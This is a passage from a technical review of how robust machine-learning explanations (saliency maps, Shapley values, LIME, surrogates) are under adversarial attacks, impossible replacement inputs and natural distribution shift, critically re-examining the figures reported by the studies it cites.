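Their own detector is open to the same objection. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018, published at a security conference in 2020), Zhang, Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker with complete access to both the classifier and the tool that explains it. An ordinary attack of this kind changes the image in small steps that move the classifier's output closer to a class the attacker has chosen, and after each step it adjusts the image to keep the total change within a set limit. An attacker who can also compute the explanation can search for an image that receives the wrong label but an explanation map close to the original.

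In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues report that the attack succeeded in changing a model's classification while keeping its explanation visually consistent with the original. A normal-looking explanation map is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the input, at least when the attacker knows that somebody will check the map.

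Shapley values must change whenever the model's output changes, but this gives little protection against an attacker, who can spread the change over so many features that the change in each is too small to see.

### Medical images with the diagnosis held fixed

Repetto and colleagues ran a much broader version of the founding experiment. They attacked eight networks trained on skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays, and tested ten explanation methods, eight for convolutional networks and two for transformers. Their budget was 2/255, a quarter of what Ghorbani and colleagues used for their headline figures. For each method, they altered 100 random images over up to 100 steps, trying to make the pixels originally ranked most important less so, and kept only the altered images whose diagnosis stayed the same.

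They compared the maps in three ways. SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two pictures look, equals 1 for identical maps. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two sets of pixel scores. They also devised a measure called ρ, which blurs each map slightly before comparing how the importance is distributed, so that a shift from one pixel to its neighbour costs little. On the skin photographs, one of the networks, ResNet50, was right about 91% of the attacked images both before and after the attack, since the attack had to preserve every prediction. Its explanations fared as follows:

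| Explanation method | SSIM (1 = identical) | ρ (1 = identical) | ℓ2 distance (0 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.78 | 9.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.58 | 50.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.53 | 0.62 | 50.1 |
| FinerCAM | 0.47 | 0.53 | 54.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.47 | 0.62 | 11.5 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.29 | 0.75 | 17.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.65 | 16.4 |
| Input × gradient | 0.23 | 0.66 | 17.2 |

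SmoothGrad ranks first in every column, but the other methods' ranks depend heavily on the measure. Gradient saliency is second of eight by ρ but sixth by SSIM. Grad-CAM is near the top by SSIM but near the bottom by ℓ2 distance. A vendor could truthfully call either method one of the more robust ones by choosing a favorable measure.

Repetto and colleagues take the high ρ of gradient saliency to mean that the overall structure of the map often survives. That may not follow, because unrelated maps can also have a high ρ. Suppose two unrelated maps each highlight a random half of the pixels with equal intensity. Without averaging, ρ would be 0.5. The paper averages over blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, which makes both maps nearly uniform and raises ρ to about 0.96. Real saliency maps are more uneven, so unrelated ones would score lower, but 0.75 is hard to interpret without knowing the ρ of two unrelated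 maps from the same network.

SmoothGrad's lead also needs checking. The method adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients. Repetto and colleagues tested it under ordinary image damage as well as under attack. For ResNet50, SSIM was 0.62 under attack, 0.62 with lowered contrast, and 0.61 both after JPEG compression and after adding speckle noise. Accuracy, however, was 90% with low contrast but only 73% with speckle noise. Such different changes probably give nearly the same SSIM because SmoothGrad's own random noise accounts for most of the difference between the maps. Running the method twice on the same unaltered image would settle the question. If the SSIM was again near 0.62, then the attack had almost no effect on SmoothGrad, and the method is more robust to attacks than the table suggests but also less repeatable.

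The optimised attack changed Grad-CAM++ explanations much more than lower contrast did, but it made less difference to gradient saliency. Gradient saliency had an SSIM of 0.36 with lower contrast and 0.29 under attack, so it did badly even without an adversary. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.95 with lower contrast and 0.53 under attack. A hospital worried only about variation between scanners could reasonably choose Grad-CAM++, but one worried about tampering would have less reason to.

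Integrated gradients, the hardest method to attack in 2017, had no clear advantage over the plain gradient on the skin photographs. On the retinal scans, with the same type of network, their SSIM was 0.68, compared with 0.30 for the plain gradient, possibly because integrated gradients multiply each average slope by the pixel's distance from a baseline. If the baseline was black, the dark background of a retinal scan would score close to zero before and after the attack, and these matching near-zero scores would raise the SSIM.

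The gap between methods was even wider for transformers. One of them, ViT, classified 94% of the attacked chest X-rays correctly. The SSIM of its explanations was 0.92 with the AttnLRP method and 0.27 with LibraGrad. Both methods explained the same network, so a hospital could not have used its prediction robustness to choose between them.

### Security software

Attacks in image experiments usually target the explanation, while studies of tabular data more often attack the prediction and then check what happens to the explanation. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, did the latter with classifiers that detect phishing sites and hostile network traffic. They compared a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, with XGBoost, which sums the outputs of trees that each correct the ones before. They computed exact Shapley values for both, so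 sampling noise cannot explain the results.

The two main attacks need only the model's outputs. ZOO slightly changes each feature in turn to estimate the slope of the output, then moves the input accordingly. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error. The budget, which limits the size of the changes, rose in steps to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The table's accuracy figures under attack are averages over all budgets. ESI, the paper's explainability stability index, is meant to run from 0 (unstable) to 1 (stable).

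| Data | Model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, ZOO | Accuracy, Square Attack | ESI, ZOO | ESI, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.287 | 0.230 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 | 0.117 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.142 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 | 0.155 |
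| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.214 | about 0.105 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.159 | about 0.105 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.140 | 0.093 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 | 0.176 |

Under the ZOO attack, XGBoost kept nearly all its accuracy on three of the four data sets, but its ESI was only 0.056 to 0.159, compared with 0.140 to 0.287 for the random forest. (The paper once gives XGBoost's range as 0.056 to 0.111, which leaves out NF-ToN-IoT.) Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that an attack too weak to fool the classifier can still mislead an analyst who relies on the explanation.

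XGBoost's accuracy under ZOO doesn't show that the model is robust. Its output is flat within each small region of inputs, so nudging a feature usually changes nothing. The slopes that ZOO estimates are therefore close to zero, and it moves the input in an essentially random direction. Square Attack, which doesn't need slopes, cut XGBoost's average accuracy on the phishing data to 0.362. Because ZOO's changes were essentially random, XGBoost's ESI of 0.111 under that attack is close to a measurement of random noise, whereas ZOO partly worked on the random forest.

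The index itself has a more basic problem. Let drift be the average change in a feature's Shapley value at a given budget. Then

ESI = 1 − (average drift over all budgets) / (drift at the largest budget).

If drift grows in proportion to the budget, its average is half its final value and ESI is 0.5, whether the final drift is 0.001 or 10. If drift reaches its final value at the smallest non-zero budget and then stays there, ESI is close to zero, even if that value is tiny. The index describes how early the explanation changes, relative to its own largest change. Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that it captures the shape of the drift curve and ignores its size, so a low ESI can't support their claim that the drift was substantial.

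The lowest ESI in the table, XGBoost's 0.056 on HIKARI-2021, shows this. The paper uses ten equally spaced budgets, starting at zero. If it averaged drift with the same trapezium rule it used for accuracy, 1/18, or 0.056, is the lowest ESI possible when drift never falls. This score means that the explanation had changed about as much as it ever would by the first step, but it doesn't measure how large that change was.

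The order of the models reverses under Square Attack on HIKARI-2021. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to the index, noting that XGBoost's drift was about ten times the random forest's (0.063 to 0.101 per feature, compared with 0.008 to 0.010). But XGBoost's Shapley values are in log-odds and the random forest's are in probabilities, and they warn against comparing the two. A change of 0.1 in log-odds moves a probability of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only 0.1. The tenfold difference could therefore be real or could come entirely from the units.

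The values in the table come from single runs. When Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the ZOO comparison with five random seeds, the random forest had the higher ESI in all five runs on UNSW-NB15, four each on Phishing and HIKARI-2021, and three on NF-ToN-IoT.

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) provides better evidence that random forests have the more stable explanations. Tolay used random noise, with no optimiser, to alter nine continuous features of network traffic. The typical change was 1% of a feature's interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of its values). He kept an altered record only if the predicted class stayed the same and the model's confidence changed by no more than 0.05. Both models classified about 98.4% of a balanced test set correctly.

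Tolay compared the five highest-scoring features before and after the change, dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.885 for the random forest (95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.907) and 0.783 for XGBoost (0.763 to 0.804). This measure doesn't depend on the units of the scores. In the median comparison, the random forest kept all five top features and XGBoost kept four, an overlap of 4/6, or 0.667. An analyst would typically see one unfamiliar feature in XGBoost's list, so "fragile" would be a strong word for it. For both models, explanations of attack traffic changed more in size than explanations of harmless traffic, and attack traffic is what analysts most need to understand.

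### When both fail together

An attack can change predictions and explanations together. In an earlier conference paper, *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), Rajhans and Khawarey attacked small neural networks and found that the Shapley values changed as accuracy fell. The Shapley values that changed most were largely those of the features with the steepest gradients.

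Some of the link between changes in explanations and changes in predictions follows from the arithmetic of Shapley values, which have to change when the model's output does. To test whether explanations are also vulnerable independently of predictions, a tester has to look at altered inputs whose output has hardly changed, as Tolay did.

The same problem affects a claim about credit scoring. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) attacked a neural network that predicts loan defaults. The attack lowered its accuracy from 81.3% to 74.3% and its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, from 0.735 to 0.658. Baviskar reports that the similarity between the SHAP values before and after the attack also fell, often before the AUROC did, and suggests using this similarity as an early warning of tampering.

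The paper reports no SHAP figures, so readers can't check whether they fell before the AUROC did. The weakest attack it lists, with a fifth of the main budget, already lowered the AUROC to about 0.712, so an early warning would have to come from smaller changes to the input. AUROC is also slow to reveal an attack because it depends only on the order of the applicants. An attack that raised every applicant's score by the same amount would leave the AUROC unchanged, but the SHAP values would have to change. A lender could get much the same warning with less computation by monitoring the scores.

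### What the attacker needs to know

Most of the strong results assume full access, which a fraudster who sees only a bank's decisions would not have. Ghorbani and colleagues, Repetto and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues needed the network's internal weights and the details of the explanation method to choose each step of their attacks. Baviskar's attacker also had the weights.

Secrecy is a weak defence, though. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can query a model, train a substitute model on its outputs, and use that substitute to build a substitute explanation tool. Repetto and colleagues cite a later attack by Tamam, Lapid and Sipper that needs only minimal access to the model.

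*eXIAA* (2025) describes a simpler procedure for changing explanations on ImageNet. For each photograph, it takes three images from the class the network ranked second and tries every combination of preset values for two settings to alter the photograph. The network's confidence in its original answer changed by less than 5% on average, except at high values of one setting, where it could change by more than 10%. The explanations, which came from gradient maps, integrated gradients and a SHAP variant of DeepLIFT, seemed less stable. Because the procedure tries many combinations for every image, it is a search for a bad case, and its results can't be compared directly with those from a single draw of random noise.

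Attackers can be limited by which inputs they can produce as well as by their access to the model. Someone who builds a phishing page controls the length of its address and most of the other features that a detector reads. Network traffic is harder to alter freely because its features depend on each other. For example, the number of packets limits the number of bytes. Rajhans and Khawarey let their attacks change every feature independently and concede that some of the resulting records could not occur in real traffic.

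### Are explanations weaker than predictions?

Repetto and colleagues rejected every altered image whose diagnosis changed, so ResNet50's accuracy could not fall, however fragile the network was. Comparing its 91% accuracy with an SSIM of 0.29 therefore can't show that predictions are more robust than explanations. Ghorbani and colleagues applied the same filter, so both experiments show only that an explanation can change while the label stays the same. Predictions also fail readily when an attacker targets them, as XGBoost's fall from 0.981 to 0.362 on the phishing data shows.

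A fair comparison would give two attackers the same model, inputs, budget and access, and have one try to change the label and the other the explanation. It would also need random noise of the same size as a control, and a second run of the explainer on unaltered inputs. Someone would still have to decide how much an explanation must change to count as a failure, a decision that isn't needed for a wrong label. Rajhans and Khawarey come closest to this design, since they report results for both labels and explanations with the same models and budgets. But both of their attacks try to change the label, and they note that the models might rank differently under an attack built to maximise explanation drift.

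## Why do some explanations depend on how the model behaves outside its data?

Even without an attacker, some explanation methods run a model on inputs unlike its training data. A prediction takes one run, on the actual input, but LIME and Shapley values often take hundreds or thousands more, on copies of the input with some features removed. A loan model can be accurate for every real applicant but erratic on these copies, which makes its explanations unreliable.

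### Removing income from a loan application

Most models can't run with a missing value, so an explanation tool "removes" a feature by replacing its value. Suppose a lender's model uses income and tax paid, and everyone in the training data paid exactly a fifth of their income in tax. One applicant earned 50,000 and paid 10,000. If the tool replaces removed values with zero, removing her income produces an applicant who earned nothing and paid 10,000 in tax. Nobody like that appears in the training data, so training didn't determine what the model should output for such an applicant.

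The table shows three models that give every real applicant the same score. Model A divides income by 100, model B divides tax by 20, and model C is a neural network that matches them on the training data.

| Model | Actual input (50, 10) | Income removed (0, 10) | Tax removed (50, 0) | Both removed (0, 0) | Shapley value, income | Shapley value, tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
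| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.65 |

The explanations of A and B differ because the models use different features. Model C's explanation is harder to defend. The model's score rises with income for every real applicant, yet the negative Shapley value implies that her income counted against her. That value comes from the model's outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 for two applicants who can't exist.

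Real data produce stranger combinations, such as people who graduated from high school before they were born and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022, *Variable importance without impossible data*). In images, pixels are often replaced with black ones. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels "dog". An explanation of its prediction for a photograph of a dog would partly reflect its response to the black pixels.

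Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often this makes an explanation wrong. They generated sets of 10,000 records with 20 features each. In a normal record, the features are all near 0 or all near 1. In the 1% that are outliers, the first five features are near the opposite value from the rest, so a correct explanation gives those five the highest scores. The outlier detector classified every record correctly. But when the tool replaced removed features with values from other records chosen at random, a quarter of the explanations were wrong even with very little noise in the data, and two-thirds at the highest noise level.

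Mixing an all-0 record with an all-1 record produces a record that looks like an outlier, and the detector flags it. The explanation method was scoring features by the detector's response to outliers that the method itself had created. When Frye and colleagues used replacement values that fitted the remaining features, the error rate was far lower.

### The argument from what people expect

The usual objection to inputs with replaced features is that the output may drop only because the inputs are unusual. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this objection too weak. They argue that, for a particular trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the output to change. Training on such inputs might have led to a different response, but it would also have produced a different model.

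Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from the data about each feature. On inputs unlike the training data, the model's output depends heavily on other things, such as the network's random initial weights and the designer's choice of settings. They call an explanation based on such outputs "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because it conveys a different kind of information from what people expect.

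One example is a version of the language model BERT trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a classification, an explanation tool replaces the word with a mask token, a placeholder for missing text, and records how far the predicted probability falls. Every explanation therefore depends on the model's output for a lone placeholder, an input that never appeared in the sentiment training. Suppose the model gives "awful" a 98% probability of being negative. If it gives the placeholder 60%, the word's importance is 0.38. A second copy, trained on the same data from different initial weights, might give every word the same probability as the first but give the placeholder 20%, and the importance would be 0.78.

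The size of the problem depends on how much those outputs vary between copies. A developer can find out by training the same model several times and comparing the explanations, though this takes a lot of compute for a large model.

### Deletion tests use the same inputs

Deletion tests also remove features and run the model again, so they depend on the same kind of input. In the loan example, model C's scores would pass such a test. Removing tax lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1 and removing income raises it to 0.9, which matches a high score for tax and a negative score for income. The scores would pass because the explanation and the test both rely on the model's outputs for the same impossible people.

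Hase and colleagues found signs of this in text classifiers. One of their tests, called sufficiency, keeps only 5% to 50% of the words and measures how much confidence the model loses. A good explanation should pick words that preserve most of it. On SNLI, a data set of sentence pairs, they tried random selections of words and kept the best-scoring one. The model was on average 1.5 percentage points more confident in its answer with the selected words than with the full text. When they repeated the search on a model trained on texts with missing words, that model was 15.4 points less confident with the selected words. The first model was apparently so confident in fragments largely because it had never trained on any.

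A second test, comprehensiveness, is the ordinary deletion test applied to words, so a larger loss of confidence is better. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the same kind of search scored 55.8 with the ordinary model and 31.6 with the model trained on incomplete texts. This result is harder to interpret because training on incomplete texts teaches a model to predict from whatever words are left. Such a model should lose less confidence when important words are deleted, even if the original score was accurate.

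### When the explanation misses a protected feature

The dependence on unrealistic inputs also matters to anyone who uses explanations to check a model for discrimination. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that used only race or gender to classify real records, including those of criminal defendants and loan applicants. LIME and SHAP could still rank a harmless feature as the most important, because both methods rely on unrealistic inputs, on which a model can behave differently than it does on real records. If a model's supplier may want to hide discrimination, an explanation from either tool that shows none is therefore weak evidence that the model is fair.

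Lin and colleagues prove a limit that shows when this can happen. If the input stays the same and the model changes, the Shapley values of d features can change by at most 2√d times the largest difference between the two models' outputs. When the method replaces removed features with baseline values or random draws, that largest difference is taken over every conceivable input, realistic or not. When it uses values that typically accompany the remaining features, known as conditional replacement, only realistic inputs count.

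Models A and C agree on every realistic input, so conditional replacement must give them identical explanations. On unrealistic inputs they differ by as much as 0.9, which happens for the person with no income and a tax bill. With two features, the limit for replacement with zeros is therefore at least 2√2 × 0.9, or about 2.5, which is easily large enough to allow the reversal in the table. Likewise, if a developer has checked a compressed copy of a model only on realistic inputs, only conditional replacement guarantees that the copy's explanations will resemble the original's.

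Frye and colleagues compared two networks that predict from census data whether somebody earns over $50,000. Training discouraged the second network from using the field for sex, but the two networks made the same prediction on 98.5% of the data. With random replacement, the overall Shapley value for sex dropped to zero in the second network. With conditional replacement, the two networks' explanations stayed similar.

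They treat the zero as a failure to detect bias, but this is less clear than it was for Slack and colleagues, whose classifiers did use the protected feature on real people. A network that ignores the field for sex may reproduce its effect through other fields, and whether it then "depends on sex" is partly a matter of definition. The 1.5% of predictions that changed could also include the cases in which the field had made the difference.

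### Realistic replacements and their costs

Conditional replacement avoids impossible inputs, but it can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. In the loan example, anyone who paid 10 in tax must have earned 50, so a tool given only one of the two features can fill in the other exactly. Either feature alone therefore gives an output of 0.5. If the average output over all applicants is 0.3, the first feature given adds 0.2 and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives income and tax 0.1 each. All three models get this explanation, even though model A does not use tax.

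No method that runs the model only on realistic inputs can do better here, because no real applicant's income varies separately from tax. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of an irrelevant feature, two of which explain the disagreement. A feature matters functionally if changing it changes the model's output, and conditionally if it adds information beyond what the other features supply. In model A, income matters functionally but not conditionally, since tax already reveals it, so two methods can disagree about income without either being wrong.

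Frye and colleagues show that conditional replacement ties an explanation closely to the data. They trained a random forest to predict whether someone had taken LSD, using ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They then trained a new forest on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the ten answers and credited each answer with the average gain in accuracy it brought. These credits agreed with the original forest's conditional Shapley values. As a model approaches perfect accuracy, its conditional explanation comes closer to describing which features predict the correct outcome.

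Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that explanations so dependent on the data distribution are unintuitive and misleading. Their own method runs the model only within the region of realistic data, without using conditional replacement. Mase and colleagues instead consider it an advantage that an explanation can credit a feature the model doesn't use. They wanted to know how race was related to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts reoffending and was not trained on race. Both views have merit because people use explanations for different purposes. An auditor may want to know whether scores track race through other fields. But a loan applicant who relies on such an explanation could waste her time trying to change a feature that the model ignores.

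Conditional replacement also has a weaker guarantee than random replacement against changes to the input. The guarantee depends on L + 2BM instead of L, where L limits how fast the output can change and B limits its size. Lin and colleagues give a formula for M for two standardised features with a normal distribution. If L and B are both 1, the two guarantees are the same when the features are independent, but the one for conditional replacement is about 4 times weaker at a correlation of 0.9 and about 11 times weaker at 0.99. The developer has to choose between protection against hidden changes to the model and protection against small changes to the input.

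Nobody knows the true distribution of missing values either, so a tool has to estimate which values go together, often with a second model that may be as hard to interpret as the first. Mase and colleagues avoid this by using only real records. Their method, cohort Shapley, starts with the average prediction for everybody, then narrows the group to people who resemble the applicant in income, then in tax, and so on. The user has to decide what counts as similar, and the computation needed for an exact result grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching about a million subsets for twenty features.

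In text, realistic replacements did badly in a direct comparison. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how much accuracy the classifier lost. They took a smaller loss to mean that the altered text was closer to the model's training data. Accuracy fell least when they used a mask token or made the network ignore the missing positions. When they filled the gaps with words from a language model and averaged over several fillings, accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best option. The measure may be unfair to this approach, because a natural replacement can change the correct answer. If "a dull film" becomes "a great film", the classifier should change its answer, but the measure counts the change as an error.

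### Training on incomplete inputs

Hase and colleagues prefer to make the model familiar with incomplete texts by training it on each text twice, once whole and once with at least half of its words hidden, under the same label. This raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets, which is a small loss for most uses.

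The greater drawback is that the explanation now describes a new model. A bank can't explain last year's decisions by retraining the classifier that made them. The repeated labels also encourage the model to guess, since a review that reads "not good" keeps its negative label when "not" is hidden. Hase and colleagues concede that the initial weights may still influence the explanations somewhat.

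Two older proposals try to fix the deletion test. ROAR removes the supposedly important features from the training data and retrains the model, so the test inputs resemble its training data. It can only evaluate a large set of explanations at once. EVAL-X scores explanations with a separate model trained on incomplete inputs, but a good score doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful to the model in use.

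### Surrogates that match only where somebody fitted them

A surrogate model can have the opposite problem if its designer fitted it only to realistic inputs. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) describes a model that predicts yes whenever x2 is at least zero, and a surrogate that applies the same rule to x1. The surrogate uses the wrong feature, but no one could tell from the original data, in which x1 and x2 are perfectly correlated. There the surrogate matches every prediction, so its fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two models agree, is 100%. If the features become independent and each is negative half the time, fidelity falls to 50%, the same as random guessing.

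They also measured fidelity on real data. Each surrogate imitated a five-layer neural network on people from one place, and they tested it on defendants from a second state, pupils from a second school district, or patients from a second county. MUSE, which summarises a whole model as a set of rules, was fitted only to the training data.

| Surrogate | Bail: original → new | School: original → new | Health: original → new |
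|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |

These figures compare the surrogate with the network, so they don't show whether the network itself made more mistakes on the new group. The table also describes an unusual use of LIME and SHAP. Lakkaraju and colleagues combined a few local explanations into a summary of the whole network and applied it to new people. Somebody who runs LIME afresh for each new patient would not carry over an old surrogate in this way. (Surrogates that they trained to withstand such shifts lost much less fidelity.)

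MUSE lost the most in all three cases. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that LIME and SHAP held up better because they also run the network on altered inputs. If so, artificial inputs are useful here, even though they cause trouble elsewhere. For example, running models A and B on a person with tax but no income would show which feature each model uses, which would help predict how each would behave in a country with different tax rates.

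Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a similar failure inside small language models. Researchers often simplify a network's internal vectors until they can plot or group them, then try to infer an algorithm from the result. Friedman and colleagues simplified the vectors in attention heads, which determine which earlier parts of a text the model draws on. A head compares the current position's vector with those of earlier positions and draws most on the best matches. They either kept only the few directions in which these vectors varied most across 1,000 training sequences or replaced each vector with the centre of its nearest cluster. They then ran the model with the simplified vectors and compared its predictions with the original's.

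The main test used models that had learned to close brackets in strings with 20 bracket types, nested at most 10 deep. With only 4 of the 32 dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on nesting patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so judging the original by the simplified version would have underestimated it. The simplified vectors recorded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but blurred the exact depth, which the original needed for the harder cases.

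Another simplification led to the opposite mistake. It used no training data and made the head draw only on its single best match. This version agreed with the original on new patterns, but on strings nested more deeply than in training, it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. Simplified models therefore don't always err in the same direction.

The gap also appeared in larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. These models were trained on Java, and the original and simplified versions agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java code, although more deeply nested Java made no visible difference. The gap was widest when one attention head was simplified and the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Agreement was then 75% on Java and as low as 61% on an unfamiliar language. A careful researcher would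 already have distrusted a simplification with 75% agreement. The bracket models are more worrying because their simplified versions matched the originals almost perfectly on familiar patterns, so a researcher testing only those patterns would have seen no sign of the problem.

Friedman and colleagues think that fitting the simplification to more varied inputs might narrow some of these gaps, but a researcher would have to guess which inputs to include. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem because they also learn from a sample of a model's activations. Even with the right inputs, a method that keeps only the directions with the most variation can discard a feature that varies little and matters only in rare cases.

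## What happens to explanations when the data change naturally?

An old surrogate model can fail on new people because nobody has refitted it. Grad-CAM and most other attribution methods avoid this problem by computing a new explanation for every input. But the model they explain may still receive unfamiliar data, even without an attacker, such as when a conservation group moves its cameras to another valley. The new photos have no matching photos from the old site, so testers can only compare average scores for the old and new data.

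### Wildlife cameras in new places

Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, used about 11,000 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras at four locations. Each photograph shows one of ten kinds of animal. They trained a network on three locations, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this with each location left out in turn.

They compared three ways of training the network. ERM (empirical risk minimisation) is ordinary training, which minimises the average error. GroupDRO minimises the error at the training location where the network does worst. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) trains the network to use features that relate to the label in the same way at every location. GroupDRO and IRM are meant to keep predictions accurate under distribution shift.

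Li and colleagues explained the networks with Grad-CAM and scored the heat maps with an insertion test, the reverse of a deletion test. They started with a blurred copy of each photograph, restored the pixels in order of their importance on the heat map, and recorded how quickly the score for the correct class recovered. They called the result fidelity, which is higher when the top-ranked pixels bring back more of the score.

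| Training method | Fidelity, familiar locations | Fidelity, new location | Fall | Fall as share of first score | Accuracy, new location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.778 | 0.584 | 0.194 | 24.9% | 46.1% |
| GroupDRO | 0.742 | 0.597 | 0.145 | 19.5% | 43.2% |
| IRM | 0.612 | 0.520 | 0.092 | 15.0% | 47.6% |

The paper gives GroupDRO's fall as 20.8%, which doesn't match its own scores.

Fidelity fell under all three methods. Li and colleagues also claim that the explanations from GroupDRO and IRM were even less robust than those from ordinary training (ERM). They base this on sample heat maps that highlighted tree branches as well as the animal, but the averages don't support it. Average fidelity fell less under both methods than under ERM, and after the shift it was slightly higher under GroupDRO than under ERM. It was lower under IRM, but it had also been much lower before the shift.

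GroupDRO's lead depends entirely on one location, where its fidelity was 0.678 and ERM's was 0.517. ERM was ahead at the other three. The claim does hold on VLCS, a benchmark that combines four collections of everyday photographs. There, ERM's fidelity on a new collection averaged 0.819, compared with 0.766 for GroupDRO and 0.760 for IRM.

The paper doesn't report accuracy at the familiar locations, so we can't tell whether the explanations got worse faster than the predictions. If ERM's accuracy there was 90%, it lost nearly half of that at the new location, which is more than the quarter lost in fidelity. If it was 55%, it lost only about 16%, which is less. The accuracy figures in the table also come from an earlier benchmark study by other researchers, so they describe different trained copies of the networks from the ones whose heat maps Li and colleagues scored.

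According to the paper's abstract, explanations can be unreliable even when the model predicts correctly. Some of the sample heat maps show this, but the averages include incorrect predictions, and all three networks misclassified more than half of the photographs from new locations. Because the insertion test tracks the score for the correct class, some of the fall in fidelity may simply reflect the fall in accuracy.

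The results show that accuracy on new data is a poor guide to fidelity. Li and colleagues also tested Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two photographs, and CGC, which trains it to keep its heat map consistent when a photograph is transformed. Accuracy at new locations was nearly the same for all three methods (47.6% for IRM, 47.9% for Mixup and 47.8% for CGC), but fidelity was far lower for CGC (0.298) than for IRM (0.520) or Mixup (0.486).

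Mahato, Poudel and Dhungana (2025) report a similar mismatch in *TriGuard*. They found that formally verified networks could have unstable attributions even though their predictions were mathematically guaranteed to be robust.

### Built-up land on other continents

Li and colleagues' second experiment used a map of the world's land divided into 997,022 cells. A network used nine attributes of each cell, describing its terrain, population and past built-up area, to predict how much of the cell was built up in 2010. The experiment treated each of nine regions in turn as the unfamiliar one.

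The explanations were input gradients. Their "scientific consistency" is the cosine similarity between their feature importance scores and those from models that experts had checked. It equals 1 if the two sets of scores point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Under ordinary training, average consistency fell from 0.535 on familiar regions to −0.113 on new ones.

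The paper calls this a fall of 32.4%. It divides the drop of 0.648 by 2, apparently because the scale runs from −1 to 1. For the wildlife cameras, it divides the change by the first score instead. That method would give a fall of 121% here, so the 32.4% isn't comparable with the 24.9% for the wildlife cameras.

The average also hides a sharp split between regions:

| New region | Scientific consistency | Prediction error (percentage points of land) |
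|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 0.855 | 0.015 |
| Africa | 0.810 | 0.075 |
| East Asia | 0.779 | 0.146 |
| Europe | 0.100 | 0.243 |
| South Asia | −0.504 | 0.226 |
| North America | −0.653 | 0.054 |
| North Africa | −0.707 | 0.071 |
| South America | −0.837 | 0.036 |
| Russia | −0.856 | 0.008 |

In three regions the explanations agreed well with the experts' models, and in five they pointed roughly the opposite way. Russia had the smallest prediction error but the worst explanations. The error in East Asia was about 18 times as large, yet its explanations were among the best. Russia's small error may not reflect much skill, since the land is mostly empty and a model could do well by predicting that almost nothing is built there.

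An explanation can score low here and still be faithful, because scientific consistency measures agreement with expert knowledge, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Suppose the network had learned that steep land gets built on, which was true of its training regions but not of Russia. A gradient that reflected this would describe the network accurately and still score badly. The drop from 0.535 to −0.113 may therefore be due to a faulty model rather than a faulty explanation method, and the small prediction errors would have hidden the fault.

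### Why did explanations of text seem to improve?

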